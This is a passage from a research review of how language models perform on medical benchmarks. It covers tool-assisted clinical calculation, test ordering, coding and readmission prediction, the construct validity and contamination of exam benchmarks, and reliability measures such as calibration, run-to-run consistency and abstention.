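GPT-4 gained nothing from code, though the comparison is slightly unfair because only the prompt without code included a worked example. Code can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't help if the model writes the wrong formula. The GLM models could run code in both conditions, so their gains came mainly from the formula.

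Warner and colleagues compared newer models on MedCalc-Bench with and without access to two tools, a calculator and code. A few improved greatly with the tools, including MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B, while others barely changed or got much worse. Hermes 4 14B answered 339 questions correctly without tools but incorrectly with them, and in 87% of these cases it never used a tool. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had only 44 such failures, but in 13 of them the tool returned the right result and the model submitted a different one.

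In Zhong and colleagues' system, the model cannot skip the calculator. GPT-5.5 looks up the rules for each calculator and writes a program to apply them. The system tests the program on eight examples, and GPT-5.5 can correct it up to four times. A small Qwen3 model then only has to extract the values from each note, and the program calculates the result. The small model got 97.5% of the individual values right. Each calculator needs about six values, so if errors were independent, all six would be right 86% of the time (0.975⁶), which is close to the actual score of 86.7%. Reading the note is now the main source of error. The programs could still contain rare mistakes, because eight random examples may not cover every branch of a scoring rule.

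Some of the benchmark's answers were also wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in its calculators, including a typo that gave every patient with liver disease too few points on a comorbidity index. Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version, so their score is not directly comparable with the oldest scores.

Results are much worse when the task is closer to ordinary clinical work. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gives models a vague request, a database of health records and a set of tools. The models must work out which calculation to do and where to find the data. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, got 33.9% of the calculations right. Models invented medical facts, made arithmetic errors and avoided using the tools.

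### Gathering information

Exam questions contain all the facts needed for an answer, but a doctor has to find them by questioning the patient, ordering tests and searching the record. Zhou and colleagues' third level measures how well models order tests. DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease in 53.6% of admissions, but ordered only 30% of the tests in the patients' records. None of the six models analysed in detail ordered as many as 40%. DeepSeek-V3's final score was 19.4%, because the scoring multiplies each correct diagnosis by the share of tests ordered.

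This score is probably too harsh. It counts every test in the record, including any unnecessary ones, so it also penalises a doctor who reaches the diagnosis with a few well-chosen tests. Clinicians who tried a small sample of these cases scored 23.5%, lower than DeepSeek-R1's 26.5%. Still, the low test counts show that models often guessed the disease early instead of ruling out alternatives.

Searching a record is difficult in other ways, and a model that knows more medicine can still be worse at finding the right patient's data. Warner and colleagues ran a preliminary test with 300 tasks in a simulated record system, such as finding a laboratory value and ordering a repeat test if the value is too old. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 70 tasks that the 235-billion-parameter version failed. In 51 of those tasks, the larger model had used the wrong patient reference.

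Evidence on how models talk to patients is more limited. In the hospital referral experiments, smaller Qwen2.5 models became less accurate as they asked more questions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*. General models did best in dialogue and decision support, while medical models did best in diagnosis. Size alone did not explain the differences. Medical training may add knowledge without teaching a model what to ask next.

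### Diagnosis, coding and risk prediction without special training

Most clinical tasks need several of these abilities at once. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on information from 300 hospital discharge summaries, with the diagnosis removed. The chatbots had to name the main diagnosis, give its ICD-9 codes and predict whether the patient would return to hospital. They had no examples or training for these tasks.

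| Model | Diagnosis | ICD-9 codes | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 79.0% | 14.6% | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 84.7% | 40.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.0% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 90.0% | 45.3% | 70.6% |

The diagnosis scores are high partly because hospital staff had already ordered the tests and written up the results. The marking was also generous, since a program accepted any diagnosis worded similarly enough to the recorded one. A related but different disease could therefore count as correct.

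Medical coding leaves much less room for error, because a model can recognise a disease and still get a digit of its code wrong. It requires exact recall, and the models were also weak at this on MedConceptsQA. Looking up codes in a database would avoid much of this problem, just as supplying the formula does for calculations.

In the readmission task, half of the patients had more than one admission, so always giving the same yes-or-no answer would score 50%. The three models without reasoning training scored lower. OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 72.6%, did better, but the researchers ran each prompt only once, on a small sample from one hospital.

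Predictions about patients seem to depend more on learning from many patients than on medical knowledge or reasoning. *EviCare* (2026) asked Qwen3 8B which new diagnoses a patient would receive. Its top ten suggestions scored 3.2 for accuracy with chain of thought and 24.6 when a separate model trained on patient records supplied evidence. Peng and colleagues found that all 18 of their models did poorly at predicting how long a patient would stay in hospital. For such tasks, models trained on coded health records, like those with the smooth scaling curves described earlier, are a better starting point than a general chatbot.

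### How strong is the evidence for each ability?

| Ability | Clinical use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | Answering factual questions | Strong for general facts, but models are less accurate on exact codes and formulas |
| Learning from examples | Extracting data from notes in a set format | Weak, because few medical tests isolate the effect |
| Following instructions | Answering patients' questions | Moderate, with large gains in clinicians' ratings but only one rater per answer |
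| Reasoning in steps | Diagnosing from a record | Strong evidence that asking for steps usually lowers scores on clinical text, and moderate evidence that training to reason helps |
| Calculating with tools | Estimating kidney function or risk | Strong when the system has the right formula, but poor results when the model must find the formula and data itself |
| Gathering information | Choosing tests and questioning patients | Weak, with mostly poor results so far |

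## What do medical exam scores measure?

Much of the evidence that language models know medicine comes from multiple-choice exams. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public exam benchmarks. A model can get an exam question right because it knows the answer, can rule out the other options, or remembers the question from its training data. All three earn the same mark, even though a real patient's case doesn't include a list of options to rule out.

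### Four exam benchmarks

The table gives the best scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) report in *From Small to Large*, a test of 14 models in September 2026. The scores for human experts come from earlier work.

| Benchmark | Typical question | Best model score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | A patient's case, then a question about diagnosis or care, from US licensing exams | 94.7% | 87% |
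| MedMCQA | A single fact, from Indian medical entrance exams | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | A research question and an abstract, with the answer yes, no or maybe | 81.6% | 78% |
| MedBullets | A patient's case, written as practice for US licensing exams | 89.1% | None published |

MedMCQA is by far the largest. According to *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024), it has more than 194,000 questions on 2,400 topics. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a sample of 1,000.

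Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public ranking of models, includes a sample question. A 27-year-old woman has chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease that affects a chloride transporter. Her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The model has to say which statement is most likely true of a vitamin deficiency that her illness could cause:

- A. It may make blood vessels grow into the cornea.
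- B. It may cause confusion, paralysed eye muscles and unsteady movement.
- C. Eating too many raw eggs may make it worse.
- D. It may prolong the prothrombin time, which means that blood clots slowly.

The disease is cystic fibrosis, which makes it hard to absorb fat and fat-soluble vitamins (A, D, E and K). A lack of vitamin K slows clotting, so the answer is option D. The other options describe deficiencies of three B vitamins.

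Scores on such questions have risen quickly. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3.5 reached 60.2% on MedQA, just above the human pass mark of 60%. By April 2026, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on MedQA because the scores no longer separated them. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, had the best score at 96.5%, and eight newer models were within half a point of it.

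Faulty questions limit how high the scores can go. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across the four benchmarks that all 12 models in their main comparison got wrong. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then classified 65 of the 107 official answers as wrong, outdated or open to dispute. No clinician has confirmed this, but until one does, a difference of less than a point between two leading models means little.

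### The same questions without the choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal used 3,076 questions in three settings. The first was ordinary multiple choice. In the second, they hid the choices and the model wrote an answer in its own words. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether that answer matched the official one. In the third, the model saw only the choices and had to reconstruct the question. They excluded PubMedQA from the last two settings because its choices are always the same, leaving 2,576 questions.

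The averages cover 12 models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. The other two are open models, which Nananukul and Kejriwal added because OpenAI and Qwen do not publish the size of their larger models.

| Benchmark | With choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% |
| All three | 82.3% | 50.9% |

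Every model did much worse without the answer choices. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and MedGemma 4B's fell the most, from 78.8% to 38.8%.

The study also compared models by size, which matters to hospitals because they can run small open models on their own computers and keep patients' data in the building. On ordinary multiple-choice questions across all four benchmarks, smaller models scored an average of 8.7 points lower than larger ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's smaller model, which still has 284 billion parameters, scored the same as its larger one. The choice of small model can matter more than size. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%.

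On the three benchmarks tested both with and without answer choices, removing the choices widened the gap between smaller and larger models from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. But measured by the ratio of their errors, multiple choice makes them look further apart. The smaller models made about 1.8 times as many errors as the larger ones with the choices and about 1.3 times as many without them.

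### Why do the scores fall?

Lucky guesses explain only about 6 points of the 31-point fall. A model that can answer 76.4% of the questions without guessing, and picks at random among four options on the rest, would score 82.3%.

Answer choices also help a model that knows part of the answer. In the cystic fibrosis question, a model could recognise three B vitamins, rule them out and choose D without having to come up with vitamin K itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal think this use of the choices explains a substantial part of the multiple-choice score. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments outside medicine in which models that saw the choices without the question beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases.

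However, hiding the choices can make a question ambiguous. A model asked for a vitamin deficiency that cystic fibrosis could cause might reply that a lack of vitamin A can cause night blindness. That is medically correct, but it doesn't match the official answer. Other questions become impossible to answer without the choices, such as a MedMCQA question that asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth.

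Lasik and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their own test by filtering for Polish exam questions that make sense without the answer options. The two studies have two Qwen models in common, so their results can be roughly compared.

| Model | Fall in the unfiltered questions | Difference in the Polish exams |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.8 points | 20.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 30.1 points | 19.9 points |

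The second column compares the open questions with the full multiple-choice exams, so the two sets of questions differ. The languages, prompts and judges also differed between the studies. Still, the smaller differences suggest that unsuitable questions caused a good part of the fall in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. The Polish filter also missed some unsuitable questions, and medical experts who checked a sample of answers threw out about 14% of the items because the question was invalid.

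An overly strict judge could also lower the scores, but the evidence suggests leniency instead. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a veterinarian to review 50 of their judge's decisions. The reviewer agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and called the other acceptance borderline. With only 25 rejections reviewed, the true share of unfair ones could still be as high as 11%, and correcting them would add 5 or 6 points to the average score. Lasik and colleagues compared their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with medical experts on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270, so the judge was too lenient.

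Cohen's kappa between that judge and the experts was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that some answers included an unnecessary, incorrect statement and some used medical terms that don't exist. The experts tended to penalise clinically relevant mistakes, while the judge's marks depended more on how closely the wording matched the official answer. Warner and colleagues noticed that some new judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, which can work in the tested model's favour. This makes the mark fairer but harder to reproduce.

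Nananukul and Kejriwal's token counts suggest that models scored lower without the answer choices partly because they reasoned less. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, had the largest falls in score, and Nananukul and Kejriwal infer that medical training makes a model rely more on the choices. But these models used more than 1,600 tokens per question with the choices and only about 200 without them, counting both prompt and answer, so they can hardly have reasoned at all without the choices. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the next largest fall, went from about 5,700 tokens to 530. Shorter answers are not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna also used far fewer tokens and lost the least.

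The average of 50.9% therefore probably underestimates what the models know, and 82.3% overestimates what they could produce without help. It is unclear how much of the difference is missing knowledge. To find out, researchers would need questions that doctors have approved for open answers, the same amount of reasoning in both settings, and a judge that accepts any medically correct reply.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

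All four benchmarks are public, so some contamination is likely. Because developers rarely publish their training data, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's third setting, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions from the answer choices alone, and GPT-5.6 Luna reconstructed 25.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed 9.3%. A reconstruction counted if it tested the same knowledge as the original, even if it left out the patient's details.

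This does not prove that a model has memorized the question. Anyone with medical training who saw the four options about corneas, confusion, raw eggs and clotting could guess that the question was about vitamins. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 as inferable from the choices and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. Models given the first half of a question almost never completed it word for word, and naming the benchmark did not help.

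Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. The averages were 88.4% and 81.0% with the answer choices visible, and 62.9% and 48.4% without them. Accuracy on the questions models could not reconstruct stayed close to the overall average, whereas it should have fallen sharply if memorized questions had been inflating the scores. The gap may exist because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When the researchers compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not clearly more likely to answer it correctly.

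That is fairly good evidence against word-for-word memorization as the main source of the scores, but it can't rule out contamination. A model may recognise a question and recall its answer without being able to work backwards from the options. It may also have trained on a paraphrase, or on a website that explains the answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal mention a more worrying result for MMLU, a general test that includes several medical subjects. When researchers hid one wrong option, which is much harder to infer than the topic of a question, GPT-4 supplied it word for word 57% of the time.

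Other methods of detecting contamination also have problems. Lasik and colleagues used a quiz in which a model has to pick the original wording of a question from among altered copies. Their estimates of contamination in the Polish exams ranged from 3% to 27%, depending on the model and year, and were not generally lower for 2026 than for 2015 and 2020. Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, yet its estimates for the 2026 exams ranged from 13.5% to 18%. Either the new exams reused old questions, or the quiz gives false positives.

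### Changing the options and the wording

If a model has learned the right answer to a question, it should reject the other options when that answer is missing. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the changed versions of these 68 questions than on the originals, even though they were prompted to reason step by step.

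DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 18 and 25 answers each, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how many. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models with reasoning training, lost the fewest. All six models are now old, and 68 questions are too few for precise estimates.

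Bedi and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But exam questions often ask for the best available option, so a model may be choosing the second-best treatment when the best one is missing. It may also have learned that "none" is rarely the right answer, which would be a failure to abstain more than a lack of medical knowledge.

Such habits can also raise a score. Lasik and colleagues made the same kind of change to some of their Polish questions. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored higher on these because it was strongly biased toward choosing "None of the answers is correct". A fair test should therefore include questions where "none" is an option but is wrong.

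Lasik and colleagues also changed questions whose options combined several statements, such as "1 and 3 are correct". The model now had to judge the statements itself, and its answer counted only if the whole set was right. Across all the changes that kept some form of list, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. Part of that fall comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, as with the medication lists described earlier. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed than with five options.

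Smaller changes can matter too:

- **Number of options.** Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, varied the number of wrong options in MedQA questions. Going from one to two cost Qwen 2.5 72B about 7 points, and going from two to three cost it another 4. The version with 1.5 billion parameters lost 14 and then 7 points, not much less than the 17 and 8 that a blind guesser would lose.
- **Paraphrase.** Guo and colleagues also cite a study of 34 models in which rewording benchmark questions lowered scores significantly.
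- **Order.** Warner and colleagues found that changing the order of the options affected results, especially for smaller models and for Grok 4, which was one of the strongest models in their comparison.
- **Instructions.** Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, told 16 models that more than one option could be correct. The median MedQA score fell from 86% to 80%. Four leading models still scored above 90%, but three others lost more than 35 points.
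- **Sample answers.** Lasik and colleagues noticed that models favoured whichever letter the prompt used to illustrate the answer format. When they removed the example and restricted the output to valid answers, Meditron3-70B rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Their best model hardly changed.

Differences in set-up can make published scores misleading. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test but 43.3% in Vals AI's. The two tests used different samples of questions, but that can't plausibly explain a 47-point gap. Command R+, also in Vals AI's ranking, scored 2.65%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Vals AI reports that the model struggled with the required answer format and occasionally left out the answer letter. Vals AI used a script and manual checks to handle such answers, but a score that far below chance probably still reflects the format more than the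 model's medical knowledge.

### Do exam scores predict work with patients?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A driving theory test is a valid measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules, but not of whether they can park. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to measure things they can't observe directly, such as depression. Alaa and colleagues argue that a language model's "medical knowledge" or "clinical reasoning" can't be observed directly either, and that developers should collect evidence of a benchmark's validity before using it to support claims about a model.

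One way to judge a medical exam is to check whether it covers the right material. Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with notes from a large academic hospital and found that it had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its cases also contained far fewer medical concepts than the notes, because exam writers leave out most details that don't help with the answer.

Another test is whether exam scores predict performance on real cases. For each MedQA question, researchers found ten patients whose notes mentioned the correct answer, a drug or diagnosis, in the doctor's assessment and plan. They tested seven models on both the exam questions and the real cases. The last column below is calculated from the other three, assuming the overall accuracy covers the same cases, and does not appear in their paper.

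| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, after a right exam answer | Real cases, after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |

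MedQA scores poorly predicted which model would do best on real cases. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA but first on the real cases, and across the seven models the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated. GPT-4's result should be interpreted with some caution because the model often gave no answer on the real notes.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a right answer on an exam question does little to predict whether a model will get the matching patients right, because the fourth column is only slightly higher than the third. That comparison understates the effect, since the third column includes the cases in the fourth. Comparing the last two columns shows it better. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the real cases right when it had answered the exam question correctly, and only about 9% when it hadn't. For four of the seven models, a wrong exam answer was a strong sign that the model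 would get the real cases wrong too, but even after a right answer, these models got more than half of the real cases wrong.

The experiment has weaknesses. Two patients who take the same drug may need it for different reasons, so the real cases did not always require the knowledge tested by the exam question. The real cases also lacked the exam's answer choices, which alone would lower the models' scores on them. Seven older models are not enough to establish how well MedQA scores predict performance on real cases in 2026.

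### Exams as a first check

Medical schools and licensing boards have good reasons to use exams for people. Examiners have refined them over decades by watching how human candidates perform, and a student who can answer hundreds of questions about patients has usually also spent years meeting them. Nobody has shown that a language model that answers exam questions well also has the skills needed to deal with patients. For example, a model can list every side effect of a medicine but leave out the question of whether the patient takes it.

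An exam is still a useful way to exclude models from tasks that depend on medical knowledge. If a model lacks the knowledge that cystic fibrosis can cause vitamin K deficiency, it is unlikely to warn a doctor about slow clotting. Exams are also cheap, and a hospital can repeat them whenever a developer updates a model. But not every clinical task requires a pass. A model that only copies blood results into a letter may not need information about what causes vitamin deficiencies. A low score is a reason to reject a model only if it results from missing knowledge rather than the answer format.

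A hospital that wants to use an exam this way should shuffle the answer options, reword some questions and hide the options where possible. It should also prefer questions published after the model's training ended, and ask doctors to check a sample of the judge's marks. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals also compare public benchmarks with their own patient records and publish only the results. Patient data would stay within each hospital, and other hospitals could see which exams had predicted performance on real cases.

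## Does reliability improve along with capability?

A higher exam score shows that a model gets more questions right, but not that it gives the same answer when asked again or recognises a question it cannot answer. Researchers have no agreed way to measure these qualities. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers to health questions. The studies used six indicators of reliability (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency), often without standard definitions.

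### Five measures of reliability

A model can improve on one of the following measures and get worse on another.

| Measure | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across runs | Give the model the same prompt several times | Share of cases with the same answer in every run |
| Stability under rewording | Change the wording but not the medical facts | Share of cases in which the answer stays the same |
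| Calibration error | Ask for a confidence with each answer, then group the answers by confidence | For each group, the gap between accuracy and average confidence, averaged in proportion to group size |
| Abstention | Include cases with no supported answer, and a way to decline | Share of those cases in which the model declines |
| Worst-case performance | Test each case in several runs and wordings | Lowest score on each case, averaged over the cases |

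Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 26 (65%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where 0 is perfect.

A model that gives a confidence of 75% for every answer and is right 75% of the time has no calibration error, but a doctor can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also calculate the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance).

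A fair test of abstention also counts how often a model declines questions it could have answered. Otherwise, a model that declines every question would get a perfect score.

If each answer scores 1 or 0, worst-case performance is the share of cases that the model gets right every time. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure that needs only one run, the unsafe confident error rate. This is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a stated confidence above a cutoff of 80%.

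### Which errors can repetition expose?

The programs that run language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Two models that both score 95% on a set of diagnoses can therefore differ in consistency. One might fail the same 5% of cases in every run, while the other has a 5% chance of failing any case, independently in each run.

| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
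|---|---|---|
| Score in a single run | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of eight correct runs on a random case | 95% | 66% (0.95⁸) |
| Share of errors that a second run exposes | None | At least 95% |
| Error rate after a majority vote of three runs | 5% | 0.7% |

The consistent model always gets all eight runs right on most cases and never does on the rest. The erratic model gets all eight right much less often, but its errors are easier to catch because a second run will nearly always give a different answer. Rerunning the consistent model can't expose its errors, so finding them takes a confirmed diagnosis, a doctor's opinion or perhaps a different model. Those errors may also all affect the same kind of patient, such as people with a particular rare disease.

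Real models fall between these extremes. *Performance of 5 Prominent Large Language Models in Surgical Knowledge Evaluation*, from 2024, gave five chatbots the same practice exams three times. On one exam, Gemini averaged 61% and Copilot 63%. Gemini was right all three times on 56% of the questions and wrong all three times on 22%. Copilot was right all three times on only 40% and wrong all three times on 18%, and its result changed between runs on the other 42%. ChatGPT 4.0 was more accurate, and its result changed on only 8% of the questions. It was wrong all three times on 4%.

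*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well repeating a question helps detect errors. The researchers asked seven open models each question ten times and measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. Entropy is zero when all runs agree. On questions about long patient records, disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. On predicting whether an emergency department admitted a patient, the AUROC was only 0.56.

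The difference depended on how often the models repeated their mistakes. On the patient records, the average agreement between runs was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. In the emergency task it was 0.83 and 0.79, so the models repeated wrong answers almost as often as right ones. A majority vote of the ten runs would have removed nearly all the erratic model's errors, but it changed these open models' accuracy by only 0.15 points, so voting can't fix most of their errors.

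Disagreement was still a useful warning. When the researchers kept only the half of the questions with the least disagreement, accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, depending on the task. A hospital could send the other half to a doctor, but it couldn't treat agreement as proof that an answer is right.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A model's low stated confidence can also serve as a warning. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked five models to answer 500 MedMCQA questions and state their confidence in each answer. The last column uses the study's 80% confidence cutoff.

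| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |

In this comparison, the more accurate models were also better calibrated. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the total error rate fell only from 21.6% to 17.2%, but confident errors fell from 18.0% to 3.4%. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about the same size.

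A comparison of two other OpenAI models suggests the same. According to *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano had a calibration error of 0.276 and an AUROC of 0.58, so its confidence was nearly useless for finding mistakes. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.062 and 0.82.

GPT-6 Sol breaks the trend. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested it in September 2026 on the same 1,373 questions from the MetaMedQA benchmark. Its calibration error was 0.146, more than twice that of GPT-5.5, though the two studies used different prompts, which may account for much of the difference. GPT-6 Sol assigned a probability of at least 90% to most of its answers (93%), including 180 of the 237 it got wrong. The official answer to 162 of the questions is "I don't know". The reported rates imply that GPT-6 Sol got 148 of these wrong, so most of its errors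 were failures to abstain.

The same study shows why a better-calibrated model may not be more useful. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, cannot write text and only assigns probabilities to options that the user supplies. Its calibration error on MetaMedQA was 0.063, much lower than GPT-6 Sol's. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, both models were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were too high, but they still ranked its answers well enough, and the model had more knowledge. A hospital that sets its own cutoff using local cases can use inflated probabilities as long as they rank answers well. Jev was also overconfident on hard diagnostic cases, where about a quarter of the answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 90% were wrong.

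Stated confidence also differs from the probability that a model assigns to the token for its answer. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared the two measures in six open models on two-option questions. Token probabilities were almost always better at separating right from wrong answers, and the advantage was generally larger in small models. Some models even chose one of the two options and then stated a probability below 50% for it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, note that stated confidence typically falls between 80 and 100, often in steps of five.

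Token probabilities are not always available, and they are hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering or writes its answer as free text. Training models to predict their own accuracy may be another solution. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models stated their confidence before answering questions from several fields, including medicine. Training raised the correlation between their confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73.

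The idea that self-assessment improves with scale goes back to the original catalogue of emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues cited an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. Only the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did better with this method than with the usual one of comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The threshold therefore applied to the advantage of one method over the other, not to whether models could judge their own answers at all. The newer medical comparisons elicit confidence differently, and their models differ in training as well as size, so they support a general improvement but can't confirm a threshold.

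### CLEAR and the humility deficit

Guo and colleagues' CLEAR, published in May 2026, is the largest test of whether models abstain when they should. It covers 17 models and more than 2.6 million runs. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenges. Each Clinical Challenge describes a difficult case and asks what the doctor should do next.

Guo and colleagues presented each question in two main forms. In one, the model chose between the right answer and up to four wrong ones. In the other, they replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and told the model to choose this if it could rule out everything else. They call the difference between the two results the humility deficit:

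humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention when it is absent

The table shows results for the journal cases with three wrong options, where guessing would score 25% in both forms.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention | Humility deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.0% | 8.1% | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8% | 21.8% | 33.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
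| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The deficit grew with size in the Gemma 3 and Llama families, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it worsens with scale. But the deficit can grow even as a model becomes more cautious, if accuracy rises faster than abstention. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, accuracy rose by 28 points and abstention by 12. A small deficit can also reflect a lack of knowledge rather than caution. Llama 3.2 1B has almost no deficit because it was guessing in both forms of the test.

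Llama 3.1 is a clearer example of caution declining with size. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, its accuracy rose by 15 points while its abstention rate fell by 11. In the Qwen 3 family, the deficit stayed between 23 and 26 points at all four sizes. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 abstained least of all the models, but in the detailed results it abstained most on the journal cases.

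The low abstention rates are more worrying than the trend. All four Gemma 3 models chose "None of the above" less often than a random guesser would, and even GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option instead of abstaining about half the time. Increasing the number of wrong options from one to three reduced GPT-5.2's abstention rate from 83.8% to 50.7%, a larger drop than in its accuracy, which fell from 90.0% to 78.5%.

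How often GPT-5.2 abstained also depended on how the option was worded. It abstained in about 50% of the journal cases when the option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". When Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. They suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards models for being helpful, but they did not test this.

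### Are forced options a fair model of practice?

A doctor who doesn't like any of the options can choose another, order a test or call a colleague. In CLEAR, a model could ask for help only in the runs that offered "I need assistance", and it could never propose another option. In the direct-answer format, it had to reply with a single token, so it couldn't name the missing answer or explain its doubts. As in Bedi and colleagues' experiment, it may also have picked a reasonable second choice, which is a less serious mistake than the score makes it look.

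A model that recognises a disease and finds that the right treatment is not on the list can truthfully choose the abstention option "None of the above", but not "I don't know". Some of the fall from 50% to 25% may therefore come from a literal reading of the options rather than a tendency to avoid admitting uncertainty.

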